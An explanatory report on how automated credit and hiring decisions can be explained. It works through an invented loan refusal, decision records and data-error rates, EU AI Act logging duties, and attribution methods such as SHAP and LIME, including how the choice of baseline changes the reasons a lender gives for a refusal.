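# Explaining automated decisions about people: what can be traced to features, training data and metrics, and where explanations fall short

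## How an automated decision is made and what can be explained about it

An automated decision about a person is one that an organisation reaches by running a computer procedure on data about that person. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) gives examples in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe: banks use such procedures to decide whether to lend to a consumer and at what interest rate, companies to select job applicants, and public bodies to decide who is eligible for a pension, housing assistance or unemployment benefit. The organisation that uses the output to decide is the decision-maker, whether it built or bought the procedure. The person it decides about is the affected person. An explanation is an account of how the output came about, in terms a person can follow.

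Some of these decisions involve no human. Upstart, a lending marketplace that supplies models to more than 100 American banks and credit unions, reports that more than 90% of its loans involve no human intervention on its side. In other cases, an employee reviews the output before deciding. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, this often makes less difference to the risk of discrimination than it seems, because employees may lack the time, context or skill to do more than rubber-stamp the computer's recommendation.

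### From past cases to a notice

In machine learning, a program derives the decision rule from examples, so nobody has to write the rule by hand. A lender's examples are its past loans. For each loan, the lender has an outcome and a set of features, which are measured inputs such as the borrower's income or number of missed payments. These records are the training data.

Someone has to define the outcome before training can start. Credit scoring usually uses a yes-or-no label, and *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) gives a common one: the borrower fell 90 days behind on payments within a fixed period. Under that label, a borrower who is regularly 60 days late counts as good, while one who lost a job, fell 95 days behind and then repaid everything counts as bad. Defining the outcome is even harder in hiring. Following earlier work by Solon Barocas and Andrew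 Selbst, Zuiderveen Borgesius asks whether a "good" employee is the one who sells the most or the one who is never late. If poorer employees live further out and get stuck in traffic, a label based on punctuality counts against them however well they work.

Lenders also see outcomes only for the loans they granted. They never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the training data leave out the people who may have been refused by mistake. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), a technical paper on giving reasons for credit scores, examines how this restriction to "booked accounts" changes the comparisons those reasons are based on.

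The developers then pick the features, partly by statistics and partly by judgement, and divide each into ranges. The German credit bureau SCHUFA publishes a scoring scheme with such ranges. Its score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of points for twelve criteria. SCHUFA gives no points for the first seven months at the current address, then 6 points, rising in yearly steps to 63 in the tenth year, and 94 from the twentieth year. A person who moved in one year and 30 days ago is still in the 6-point range and enters the next one a day later.

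In the classical workflow, each range next receives a number called its "weight of evidence", which is the logarithm of the ratio of the range's share of all defaulters to its share of all other borrowers. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, then gives each feature a weight. During training, the program uses a set of weights to calculate every past borrower's probability of default, compares these probabilities with what happened, and adjusts the weights until no further change improves the fit.

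According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), logistic regression became the industry's default by the 1990s, and nothing has displaced it in regulated retail lending. The paper attributes this to the method's probability outputs, its directly interpretable weights and its acceptance by regulators. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) notes that logistic regression is often too simple to capture complex patterns, in which case more flexible models may predict better. However, those models are much harder to interpret.

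Once the weights are fixed, the lender can apply the model to someone new. After collecting the applicant's features, the lender uses the model to turn them into a score and compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to approve the application. The lender then sends the applicant a notice of the result. A bank that declines an application because of a credit score also needs to explain which characteristics in the credit record account for that score.

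A score is separate from the decision, and different organisations may produce them. The credit bureau SCHUFA notes that its score is one of several kinds of data banks check. An applicant can therefore receive a good explanation of the score and still not know why the bank refused the application.

### An invented loan application

The lender, the applicant and the numbers that follow are invented, and the model is simpler than those in commercial use. It has four features and computes

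z = 1.5 + 0.04 × income − 3 × share of credit limit used − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at address

with income in thousands of euros. The applicant has an income of 40, uses half of the available credit limit, has missed one payment and has lived at the same address for two years.

| Part of the formula | Recorded value | Weight | Adds to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | +1.5 |
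| Income (thousand euros) | 40 | +0.04 | +1.6 |
| Share of credit limit used | 0.5 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Years at address | 2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| **z** | | | **1.0** |

The quantity z is the logarithm of the odds of repayment, and a standard formula converts it into a probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.0)) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73

The lender approves loans at a probability of 0.80 or more, which on the z scale is the natural logarithm of 0.80/0.20, or 1.386. The applicant's score is 0.386 below that, so the lender refuses the loan.

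The weights came from the training data, but the lender chose the threshold. One way to set it is to find the break-even point, which is a repayment probability of exactly 0.80 for a lender that earns €1,000 on a repaid loan and loses €4,000 on a default. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe the threshold as the amount of "inductive risk" a decision-maker accepts, meaning the risk of being wrong about some people, and regard setting it as an ethical decision. In the example, the lender rejects all applicants with these features, even though 73 of every 100 would repay if the model's probabilities are right.

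### Explaining the model and explaining one decision

A model-level explanation describes how a model behaves across everyone it is applied to. A decision-level explanation gives the reasons for one person's result. Much of the technical literature calls these "global" and "local" explanations.

"Each missed payment lowers z by 0.8" is a model-level statement that is true for everyone who applies to the invented lender. Suppose a second applicant has an income of 20, uses 60% of the credit limit, has never missed a payment and has been at the same address for three years. Then z is 1.5 + 0.8 − 1.8 − 0 + 0.3 = 0.8, the probability is 0.69, and the lender refuses this loan too. The statement about missed payments is still true, but it doesn't explain this refusal because the applicant has missed none.

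Anyone who has the whole formula and a person's recorded values can calculate that person's score. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, gives the general rule that whoever can interpret a model globally can explain a single prediction. This rule helps when a model is simple enough for a person to follow the full calculation. For highly complex models, according to the survey, global methods commonly have the more modest aim of understanding only parts of the model. A summary of that sort, such as a ranking of features by their average importance, does not show how the model reached one applicant's result. Decision-level methods address individual results. They include feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its effect on one person's score, and counterfactual explanations, which state what different inputs would have changed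 the result.

Even with a published points table, people may not learn the reasons for their own score. SCHUFA advertises its new score as the world's first completely transparent one, with points that consumers can add up themselves. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report from the federation of German consumer organisations, collects complaints that reached local advice centres between March and May 2026. A consumer in Bavaria asked SCHUFA specific questions and received a general explanation of the procedure. One in Saxony could not see which factors had changed their rating. One in Lower Saxony disputed the recorded age of a home address. The consumer reported that SCHUFA would correct it only in return for a registration certificate, which costs money, and did not disclose where the entry had come from.

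The clearest case is the address one, where the table shows what two years at an address are worth but not how many years SCHUFA has on file for this person or who supplied the figure. The complaint about a changed rating has a different cause. Many of the consumers were comparing a score from the old system with one from the new, and a table for the new formula cannot explain the difference. These are the consumers' own accounts, and vzbv describes them as especially striking cases that do not show how common such problems are. SCHUFA also offers an online account and an explanation tool, so some consumers may have missed reasons that were available there.

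The two levels are less separate than their definitions suggest. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) calls the label "decision-level" potentially misleading, because an explanation of one decision also conveys information that can apply beyond it. An applicant who learns that a missed payment led to their loan being refused will expect another missed payment to count against them too. If the model does not behave that way in similar cases, the explanation has misled the applicant, even if it was accurate about this refusal.

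### Accepting the decision or disputing it

The refused applicant can use an explanation for recourse or for contestation. Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time, for instance by paying off part of a debt. Contestation means showing that the decision was wrong and that the lender should reverse it. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, a person who seeks recourse trusts the lender's judgement that they would not have repaid and tries to change both that fact and the decision, while a person who contests maintains that they would have repaid all along.

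The same paper distinguishes two ways a decision can be wrong. In the paper's terms, a decision is normatively correct if it matches y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Nobody can observe y in advance, so the lender's policy is to compare p(x), the probability of repayment given the applicant's true features x, with a chosen threshold. A decision is epistemically correct if it follows from that comparison. In practice, the lender has only an estimate of p, which is the trained model, and a record of x, which may contain errors. A rejected applicant can therefore be right that they would have repaid, even though the lender applied its policy faultlessly. An applicant can also be right that the lender's own policy should have approved them, if errors in the model or the record led to the rejection.

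The missed payment in the invented application shows how contestation and recourse differ. If it belongs to another customer with a similar name, the applicant has a ground for contestation, because without it z is 1.8, the probability is 0.86, and the lender's own rule approves the loan. If the missed payment is genuine, the applicant cannot undo it, and recourse has to come from changing another feature or waiting. Real scores often reduce the effect of such entries over time. SCHUFA gives 264 points to a person with no payment default, 100 to one who has just settled a default, 135 a year after the settlement and 152 from two years on.

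Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse and contestation involve different relationships between the parties. Recourse is forward-looking and cooperative, since the applicant accepts the decision as unproblematic and wants advice. An applicant who contests a decision is looking back at it and has an adversarial relationship with the decision-maker, who may have reasons not to help, such as the risk of losing trust or being held liable. Huang and Grote consider information sufficient for contestation if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to warrant a review, even if it doesn't prove the error. When a person at the bank makes the final decision, the applicant also has to find out how that person used the model's output. A lender that only advises the applicant to use less of their credit limit supports recourse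 well but assumes that the refusal was right.

Developers also use explanations to find bugs, choose features and improve the training data, according to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025). The developer of the invented model might want to know whether the weight of −0.8 still fits newer loans, or why the model fails on one unusual group of applicants. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of explanation methods for language models, says developers may prefer decision-level explanations for debugging unusual cases and model-level ones for improving a component. Clients and customers need an account of the decision that directly affects them.

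An auditor or a regulator asks whether the lender should be using the model at all. Huang and Grote call this justification and distinguish it from recourse and contestation because it concerns the whole population of applicants. Statistical experts have to answer questions such as whether the model is reliable and whether it works about equally well for different groups. The developers and the decision-maker bear the burden of proof, whereas in contestation it falls on the affected person, who usually has the least information of anyone involved. Explainability also matters to financial supervisors. *Managing explanations* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, calls it essential for accountability, regulatory compliance and consumer trust.

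One document will rarely serve all of them. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* observes that the formality auditors require can conflict with the simplicity users want. The available methods also tend to suit the people who build models. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), many began as tools for developers and researchers to inspect their own work, so it is unclear how well they suit anyone else. *Information That Matters* (2024), an empirical study of what people without technical training need to know about such systems, starts from the observation that current explanations rarely meet the needs of the people the decisions affect.

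The applicant with the score of 0.73 has a notice of refusal and, at this point, no way to answer any of the following:

- Which data did the lender hold, where did they come from, and were they correct?
- Which features pulled the score below the threshold, and in comparison with whom?
- Which past borrowers shaped the weights, and how much do they resemble this applicant?
- How often is the lender wrong about people with a score like this one?
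- Is there something to change before applying again, or is there a mistake to prove?

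## What has to be recorded when a decision is made

Suppose the refused applicant applied in March and asks for an explanation in November. By then the credit bureau may have corrected the file, the applicant may have paid off a card, and the lender may have retrained the model or moved the threshold. If an employee runs the application again, the result will reflect the data, model and threshold in use in November. To explain the March refusal, the lender needs the values, model and threshold it used in March, which it has only if it stored them at the time.

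Courts have a further reason to insist on records made at the time of the decision. In 2020 the US Supreme Court restated the rule that judges review a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and that reasons supplied later are suspect. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) extends this reasoning to decision records in general, because a reader cannot tell even an accurate record written afterwards from a rationalisation. Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is true and if people can use it, with no other material than the sources it refers to, to explain the result, see how far anyone may rely on it, work it out again and challenge it. To test whether a record needs an item, Brandes removes the item and asks which of these four tasks becomes impossible.

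### The record, item by item

*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review of automated research systems, lists what people may need to know later about a step that a model decided. The list includes the model version, the exact input and its preparation, the decision rule and the action that followed. A lender also needs to know where each input came from and what any employee changed. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022) calls an audit trail of this kind the "provenance of the decision" and includes in it who was responsible for each step. For the invented refusal, a full record might look like this:

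| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input values | Income 40; share of credit limit used 0.5; missed payments 1; years at address 2 |
| Source and date of each | Income and address: application form, 2 March. Credit use and missed payments: credit bureau file, 3 March |
| Rules for features | Share used = total debt on all cards divided by total limit |
| Model | Version 3, with its weights |
| Score and threshold | 0.73 and 0.80 |
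| Human change | None |
| Result | Refused, 3 March |

Without a record of the input values, the lender has to use the applicant's current file. If the bureau has since deleted a missed payment that was never the applicant's, z is now 1.8 and the model approves. If the missed payment is genuine but the applicant has since cut the share of credit used from 0.5 to 0.35, z is 1.45, the probability is 0.81 and the model also approves. In both cases, the current data do not reproduce the refusal, and the lender cannot tell whether it was based on a mistake or on circumstances that have changed.

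Applicants need to know the source of a value to know where to send a correction. The consumer in Lower Saxony who disputed a recorded address, in vzbv's collection of complaints, did not have that information. Applicants also need the date of a value to see whether it is out of date. If the bureau's figure for credit use dates from January and the applicant paid the card down in February, the lender that decided the application in March used a figure from before the payment. Values often pass through several organisations before they reach the lender, so *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposes tracing the whole flow of data that leads up to a decision, along with everyone involved in it.

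The rules that turn raw records into features are easy to overlook. Suppose the applicant owes €1,000 on a card with a €1,000 limit and €1,000 on another with a €3,000 limit. Dividing total debt by total limit gives 0.5. Averaging the two cards' debt-to-limit ratios gives 0.67, and z falls from 1.0 to 0.5. Even with both card statements, the applicant can't check the lender's figure without knowing which rule the lender used.

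If the model version isn't recorded, a decision can later be explained with the wrong model without anyone noticing. Suppose the lender retrains the model in June. The weight on credit use goes from −3 to −4, the weight on missed payments goes from −0.8 to −0.3, and the rest stay the same. For this applicant z is 1.5 + 1.6 − 2.0 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.0, as before, so the new model would also lead to a refusal, but for different reasons. If the applicant proves in November that the missed payment was someone else's, an employee using the June model will wrongly conclude that it made no difference, because z without it is 1.3, still below the threshold of 1.386. Under the March model, which was used for the decision, z without it is 1.8, so the loan would have been approved.

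If the lender recorded only "refused", nobody can work out how close the applicant came to approval. If it recorded the score of 0.73 but not the threshold, and has since lowered the threshold to 0.70, the refusal looks like a malfunction or an employee's intervention.

When a person intervenes in a decision, the intervention needs its own entry. If the model approved an application but an employee refused it because a payslip looked forged, any explanation computed from the model would account for an approval. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) therefore recommends recording not only the model's inputs and outputs but also how the system presents information to its users and what people do when they make the final decision. Brandes considers an ordinary event log enough when there was nothing left to settle. Where someone used judgement, the record has to include the rule and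 how they applied it, since nobody can recompute a judgement.

### How false inputs arise

A lender can keep all of these records and still have stored something false about the applicant. Their accuracy depends largely on how outside records are matched to a person's file. The Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) describes how roughly 30,000 creditors, collection agencies and public offices send data to the three national credit bureaus in the United States, which sort them into files on about 200 million people. A Social Security number would identify the person, but it is often missing, and people mistype it, so the bureaus accept a record whose number does not match if the other details match well enough.

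This rule can match a person's records despite a typing error, but it can also match records that belong to someone else. Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup Improving the Accuracy of Credit Reports* (2024) calls the result a "mixed file", which can arise when two people have similar names or lived at the same address at different times. Consumer Reports wants the bureaus to match the full name, the date of birth and all nine digits of the number. Stricter matching would presumably miss some records that do belong to the person.

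Other errors start with the creditor, who may report an on-time payment as late or leave a settled debt listed as outstanding. Entries also become outdated. One problem in job background checks is criminal records that omit the outcome of a case, according to Maryland Today's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out*. A dismissed charge can then appear to be still open.

When an attribute is inferred, there may be no underlying record to correct. Suppose the lender had estimated the applicant's income from job title and postcode as 40 when it was really 50. With an income of 50, z is 1.4, just above the threshold, and the lender approves the loan. The applicant can find this error only if the lender shows the value and marks it as an estimate.

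### The refusal with another person's missed payment

Now let the missed payment in the invented application belong to a namesake. The lender's record gives the credit bureau as the source, and the bureau's file leads to a card account whose holder has a different date of birth. The lender sets missed payments to zero and leaves everything else as it stood on 3 March, including the model and the threshold:

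z = 1.5 + 1.6 − 1.5 − 0 + 0.2 = 1.8

1 / (1 + e^(−1.8)) = 1 / (1 + 0.165) = 0.86

The probability is above 0.80, so the loan meets the lender's own rule for approval. Brandes makes the general point that a reviewer can use a good record to see where a decision went wrong.

Many errors would not change the result. The applicant was 0.386 short, and each year at the address adds 0.1, so a mistake in the address history matters only if it understates the time there by at least four years. If the file says two years and the applicant has lived there for five, correcting the error raises z to 1.3 and the refusal stands.

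### How often files contain errors

In a study delivered to Congress in December 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission measured how often credit reports contain errors and how often correcting them changes a credit score. Researchers drew a random sample, adjusted it to match the national spread of credit scores, and reviewed credit reports by telephone with 1,001 people. They then prepared formal disputes about any error that could affect a score, waited at least eight weeks, and obtained the reports again.

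- 262 people (26%) identified at least one potentially material error.
- 206 (21%) had at least one report changed after the dispute.
- 129 (13%) had a different credit score as a result, which was lower in nine cases.
- 52 (5%) moved into a better risk tier, where a lender might offer a lower interest rate.

The study counted an error as confirmed when the bureau changed the report. The bureaus rejected some or all of the disputes of 165 people. A year later, researchers interviewed 121 people with rejected disputes. Of these, 37 now accepted the bureau's version and 84 still believed that something was wrong. The 26% therefore includes some false alarms, and the 21% may leave out real errors. Response rates were also low, at 2.2% in one of the lowest score bands and 6.7% in one of the highest.

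Consumers alleged that the item was not theirs in more than 80% of disputes about debts in collection and about 35% of disputes about ordinary accounts. The Federal Trade Commission could not tell whether the creditor or the credit bureau had introduced an error, because it designed its study around what a consumer sees.

Later figures come from weaker designs. Ejaz (2021), testifying to Congress for Consumer Reports, described a survey of nearly 6,000 volunteers in which 34% found an error in their credit report and 11% found one in their account information. When Consumer Reports repeated the exercise in February 2024, 44% of the roughly 3,250 people who had managed to see a report found an error, and 27% found one concerning a debt. The increase does not show that credit files got worse, because the participants were volunteers, the 2024 group had far more low-income households than the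 population, and nobody verified the errors. In a nationally representative survey in October 2023, only 11% of those who had ever checked their report had spotted an error, but they had to notice errors unaided and remember them.

Despite its age, the 2012 study is still a better guide to how often errors matter than the number of complaints, which shows how many people are dissatisfied. The National Consumer Law Center relied on the study in a June 2026 brief, which also reports that 5 million people complained about the three bureaus to the federal consumer regulator in 2025 (NCLC, 2026).

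Measured error rates are much higher for the background checks that employers and landlords use. In *The problem with criminal records*, Lageson and Stewart (2024) compared official state reports on 101 people with two private-sector checks on each of them, one regulated by federal law and one unregulated. The regulated check had at least one false entry for 60% of participants, and the unregulated check had at least one for 50%. About 90% of participants had at least one genuine charge missing. According to The Society Pages, a sociology site, the study took place in New Jersey and all the participants had criminal records, so the rates don't apply to applicants in general. With only 101 people, the gap between 60% and 50% may be due to chance.

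### What the AI Act requires organisations to log

The European Union's AI Act treats credit scoring and recruitment as high-risk uses. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Under Article 19, the provider, which is the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*). Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires. The amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left the three articles unchanged, and the logging requirement applies to credit scoring and recruitment from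 2 December 2027, according to an annotated edition of *Article 12*.

A conscientious developer could meet the requirement by keeping records close to those in the table above. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, recommends logging each use of the model with its details, and giving every dataset and training run an identifier. But Article 12 prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must cover the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For credit scoring, the Act requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". A supervisor could read that as including the stored inputs and the model version, and a lender could argue for less. Technical standards might settle the point, but the amending law cites delays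 in preparing them.

Article 12 lists the purposes of the logs as identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring after sale, and monitoring by the deployer. It does not include explaining one person's result, which is largely why the logs can leave out information needed for that. Article 26 requires input data to be "relevant and sufficiently representative" where the deployer controls them, but an input can meet that standard even if it belongs to another person with the same name. Neither article requires a credit or recruitment log to record the source of each value.

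Records can also omit the human part of a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and versions are insufficient, because many serious failures come from how people delegate to a system and oversee it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, though proof requires a named reviewer with authority to decide and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

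The duty to keep logs also has a time limit. Unless the system's purpose or another law requires longer storage, an employer that rejects a candidate in March may be free to delete the log in September, so a candidate who asks about the decision in November could be too late.

More detailed duties don't guarantee useful records either. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires online platforms to give reasons each time they restrict a user's content. Brandes examined 25 published statements from 25 platforms and found that 18 didn't explain in free text why the content fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked. A false record is harder still to detect, because a check that reads only the record can't distinguish it from a true one of the same form. Exposing it takes outside evidence, such as a second record kept by someone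 the decision-maker doesn't control. In the loan case, that could be the credit bureau's log of what it sent the lender on 3 March.

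## Tracing a decision to input features

Once the lender has the stored inputs and the right model version, it can work out how each feature affected the score. The lender needs no special method for the invented model because z is a sum, and each term is the amount one feature added or subtracted.

These terms are exact, but they don't yet explain a refusal. The applicant's income adds 1.6, which looks favourable, but an income of 50 would add 2.0. Each term compares the applicant with someone whose value for that feature is zero, and hardly anyone applies for a loan with no income. The lender therefore needs a more sensible baseline, a reference person or group to compare the applicant with.

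Suppose the average applicant to this lender has an income of 50, uses 30% of the credit limit, has 0.2 missed payments and has lived at the same address for six years. That gives a z of 3.04. The attribution for each feature is its weight times the difference between the two people:

| Feature | Applicant | Average applicant | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand euros) | 40 | 50 | +0.04 | −0.40 |
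| Share of credit limit used | 0.5 | 0.3 | −3 | −0.60 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.64 |
| Years at address | 2 | 6 | +0.1 | −0.40 |
| **Total** | | | | **−2.04** |

The total is exactly the gap between 3.04 and the applicant's 1.0. All four features count against the applicant, and the missed payment counts most. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a method from the bank Wells Fargo that uses this subtraction for any additive model, one that adds up a separate effect for each feature. The effects can be straight lines, curves or points, so the subtraction also works for a points table like SCHUFA's.

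### Shapley values

The subtraction no longer works when features act together. Suppose the lender adds a rule that takes another 0.6 off z if an applicant has missed a payment and also uses more than 40% of the credit limit. We start with a baseline person who has missed no payment and uses 30%, and change one feature at a time to match the applicant. The extra 0.6 comes off only once both credit use and the missed payment have changed, so all of it is attributed to whichever of the two changes last.

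In 1953 Lloyd Shapley solved the same problem for games in which players earn more together than apart. His solution is to average each player's contribution over every order in which the players could join. Under the lender's extra rule, credit use and the missed payment would each get 0.3 of the 0.6. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this idea to model predictions under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The attribution for feature i is

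φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest count as absent, so the second bracket is the change when feature i joins. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With four features, the empty set has a weight of 1/4, each set of one or two other features has 1/12, and the set of all three others has 1/4.

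In every order, the steps take the output from the baseline's score to the applicant's, so they add up to the gap between the two scores. The features' average steps therefore add up to the same gap. In an additive model, a feature's step is the same size in every order, so the table above already contains the Shapley values.

A model can't run with a feature missing, so an "absent" feature has to be given some other value. Nair and colleagues use the values of one reference person, a version known as Baseline Shapley. Most software uses a background sample of real people instead. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an applicant with a good payment history, low savings and a large loan. To estimate what the payment history contributes on its own, the program combines it with the savings and loan sizes of people in the sample and averages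 the predictions.

Lundberg and Lee's own definition averages only over people who share the applicant's known values. These averages are hard to estimate, so in practice Lundberg and Lee treat the features as independent, which again means filling in values from the sample.

Lundberg and Lee also prove that only one set of attributions meets three conditions: the attributions add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. But the proof takes as given v, the model's output when only some features are present. Someone has to decide how to fill in the absent features, and a different decision gives different attributions.

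The number of feature sets doubles with each extra feature. For one reference person and 20 features, an exact calculation takes about a million model runs, which Nair and colleagues consider feasible. For larger problems, programs use shortcuts such as Kernel SHAP, which works with any model and estimates the values from some of the sets, or Tree SHAP, which uses the structure of decision trees. Even so, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions with 100 background people.

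### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces the model with a simple one that is roughly right near one person. The program creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant, runs the model on each, and gives copies closer to the applicant more weight. It then fits a simple formula g to the results. In the notation of Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, with u for an altered copy, x for the applicant and f for the model, g is the formula that minimises

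Σ π(u) × (f(u) − g(u))² + Ω(g), where π(u) = exp(−‖u − x‖² / σ²)

The term Ω(g) penalises complicated formulas, and σ sets how far "near" extends.

If the program fits a straight line to z in the invented model, with no penalty, it recovers the model's weights of 0.04, −3, −0.8 and 0.1. These are slopes, so they describe the effect of a small change and don't compare the applicant with another person. They also depend on the units. Credit use has the largest slope, but if the lender recorded it in percentage points, its slope would be −0.03, smaller in size than the slope for income. An analyst therefore has to put the features on a common scale before ranking them. Nair and colleagues consider LIME unsuitable for refusals when the refused and approved applicants are far apart, because a line that fits well around one may fit badly around the other.

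Integrated gradients is a method for models whose output changes smoothly, such as neural networks. It follows a straight path from a baseline b to the applicant x, averages the slope for each feature along the way, and multiplies that average by the difference between the two people:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

In the invented model the slopes are constant, so the results match the table. With the extra rule, integrated gradients would miss the 0.6, because the rule adds a sudden step without changing the slope on either side. The same problem arises with decision trees, which consist entirely of such steps.

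### Rankings for the whole model

Permutation importance and partial dependence describe a model's behaviour across all applicants. To find a feature's permutation importance, an analyst shuffles its values among the applicants and measures how much worse the predictions become. For partial dependence, the analyst sets the feature to one value for everyone, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. In the invented model, the average prediction falls by 0.8 with each additional missed payment.

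Neither method can give one applicant a reason for the decision, but comparing that applicant with the average applicant can. For the second refused applicant described at the start, who had missed no payments, the clean payment record adds 0.16 to z and the low income subtracts 1.20 in this comparison.

Nair and colleagues' example, which uses simulated credit-card data, shows the same thing in a neural network. Credit age, the time since a person first took out credit, has by far the highest permutation importance. It also accounts for 59% of the gap between one refused applicant and the baseline. For another refused applicant, late payments account for 76% and credit age for only 30%. (The shares can add up to more than 100% because other features count in the applicant's favour.)

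A figure for the whole population can have the wrong sign for an individual. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* includes a simulation in which a short credit history raises the risk for people who use little of their credit limit and lowers it for heavy users. Among applicants for whom the length of the history mattered, the population-wide weight of evidence had the right sign in only 28% of cases. The simulation had this reversal built in, so the 28% doesn't measure how common the problem is in real lending.

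### Choosing the baseline

The lender could also compare the refused applicant with people it only just approved. Suppose they have an average income of 45, use 40% of their limit, have 0.8 missed payments and have lived at the same address for four years. Their z is 1.86, and the attributions change:

| Feature | Against the average applicant | Against narrowly approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
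| Income | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Share of credit limit used | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Missed payments | −0.64 | −0.16 |
| Years at address | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| **Total** | **−2.04** | **−0.86** |

When the applicant is compared with people who were narrowly approved, the missed payment drops from first place to last, and credit use becomes the main reason. The applicant and the model haven't changed. Missed payments are common in that group, so having one hardly sets the applicant apart.

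*Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on refusal notices, lets lenders choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either the average of all applicants or the average of those at or slightly above the passing score. Lenders may also use another method that gives substantially similar results. In the invented case, the two comparisons lead to different main reasons for refusal.

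*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* measures how much the choice of comparison group matters in simulated credit files. It compares each refused applicant with 50 people who narrowly passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching from random to similar people changed the main reason for refusal in 32% of cases. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it in about 7%, so the choice of comparison group mattered more than the model's errors.

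One applicant, chosen for the paper because the change was especially large, had a recent serious late payment and used 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000. Late payments were the leading reason when the applicant was compared with people chosen at random, who also used 53% of their credit on average but only about half of whom had any late payment. Card debt was the leading reason when the comparison was with similar people, who had all had a late payment but used 27% on average.

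Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a baseline close to the threshold, because a refusal notice explains why the lender refused rather than approved, and applicants need to learn where they fell short of qualifying. By that standard, the baseline in Nair and colleagues' example is too favourable. Its default probability is 1.6%, but the lender would accept up to 25%. Nair and colleagues also discuss using the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, but they expect this would be hard to explain to customers because the point differs from person to person.

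The argument for a baseline near the threshold is convincing for recourse but weaker for contestation. Suppose again that the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name. Deleting it reverses the refusal, whichever baseline the lender used. But it ranks last, at −0.16, in the comparison with narrowly approved applicants, so an applicant given only the top two or three reasons would not learn from them about the one entry worth disputing.

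### From attributions to a refusal letter

US law requires lenders to state the "principal reasons" for a refusal. In Nair and colleagues' method, the lender groups related features, calculates each group's contribution, identifies the largest contributions and puts them into words. The CFPB commentary doesn't set a number of reasons but says more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one.

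With the average applicant as the baseline, a letter with two reasons would list "missed payments" and "share of credit limit used". The applicant wouldn't learn how much each one mattered, whom the lender compared them with, or what values it had on file. The lender also doesn't have to say in which direction a factor counted. According to the commentary, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Someone who has lived at an address for ten years but whose file lists two years could read that phrase without suspecting a mistake.

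Grouping related features prevents a letter from giving the same reason several times. For one of Nair and colleagues' refused applicants, three measures of late payments accounted for 31%, 29% and 17% of the gap, and credit age for 27%. Without grouping, a letter with two reasons would have mentioned late payments twice and omitted credit age. A group's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its members' values, so a lender can't just add them up. For the same applicant, two measures of debt contributed −0.17 in total when treated separately and −0.33 when treated as a group.

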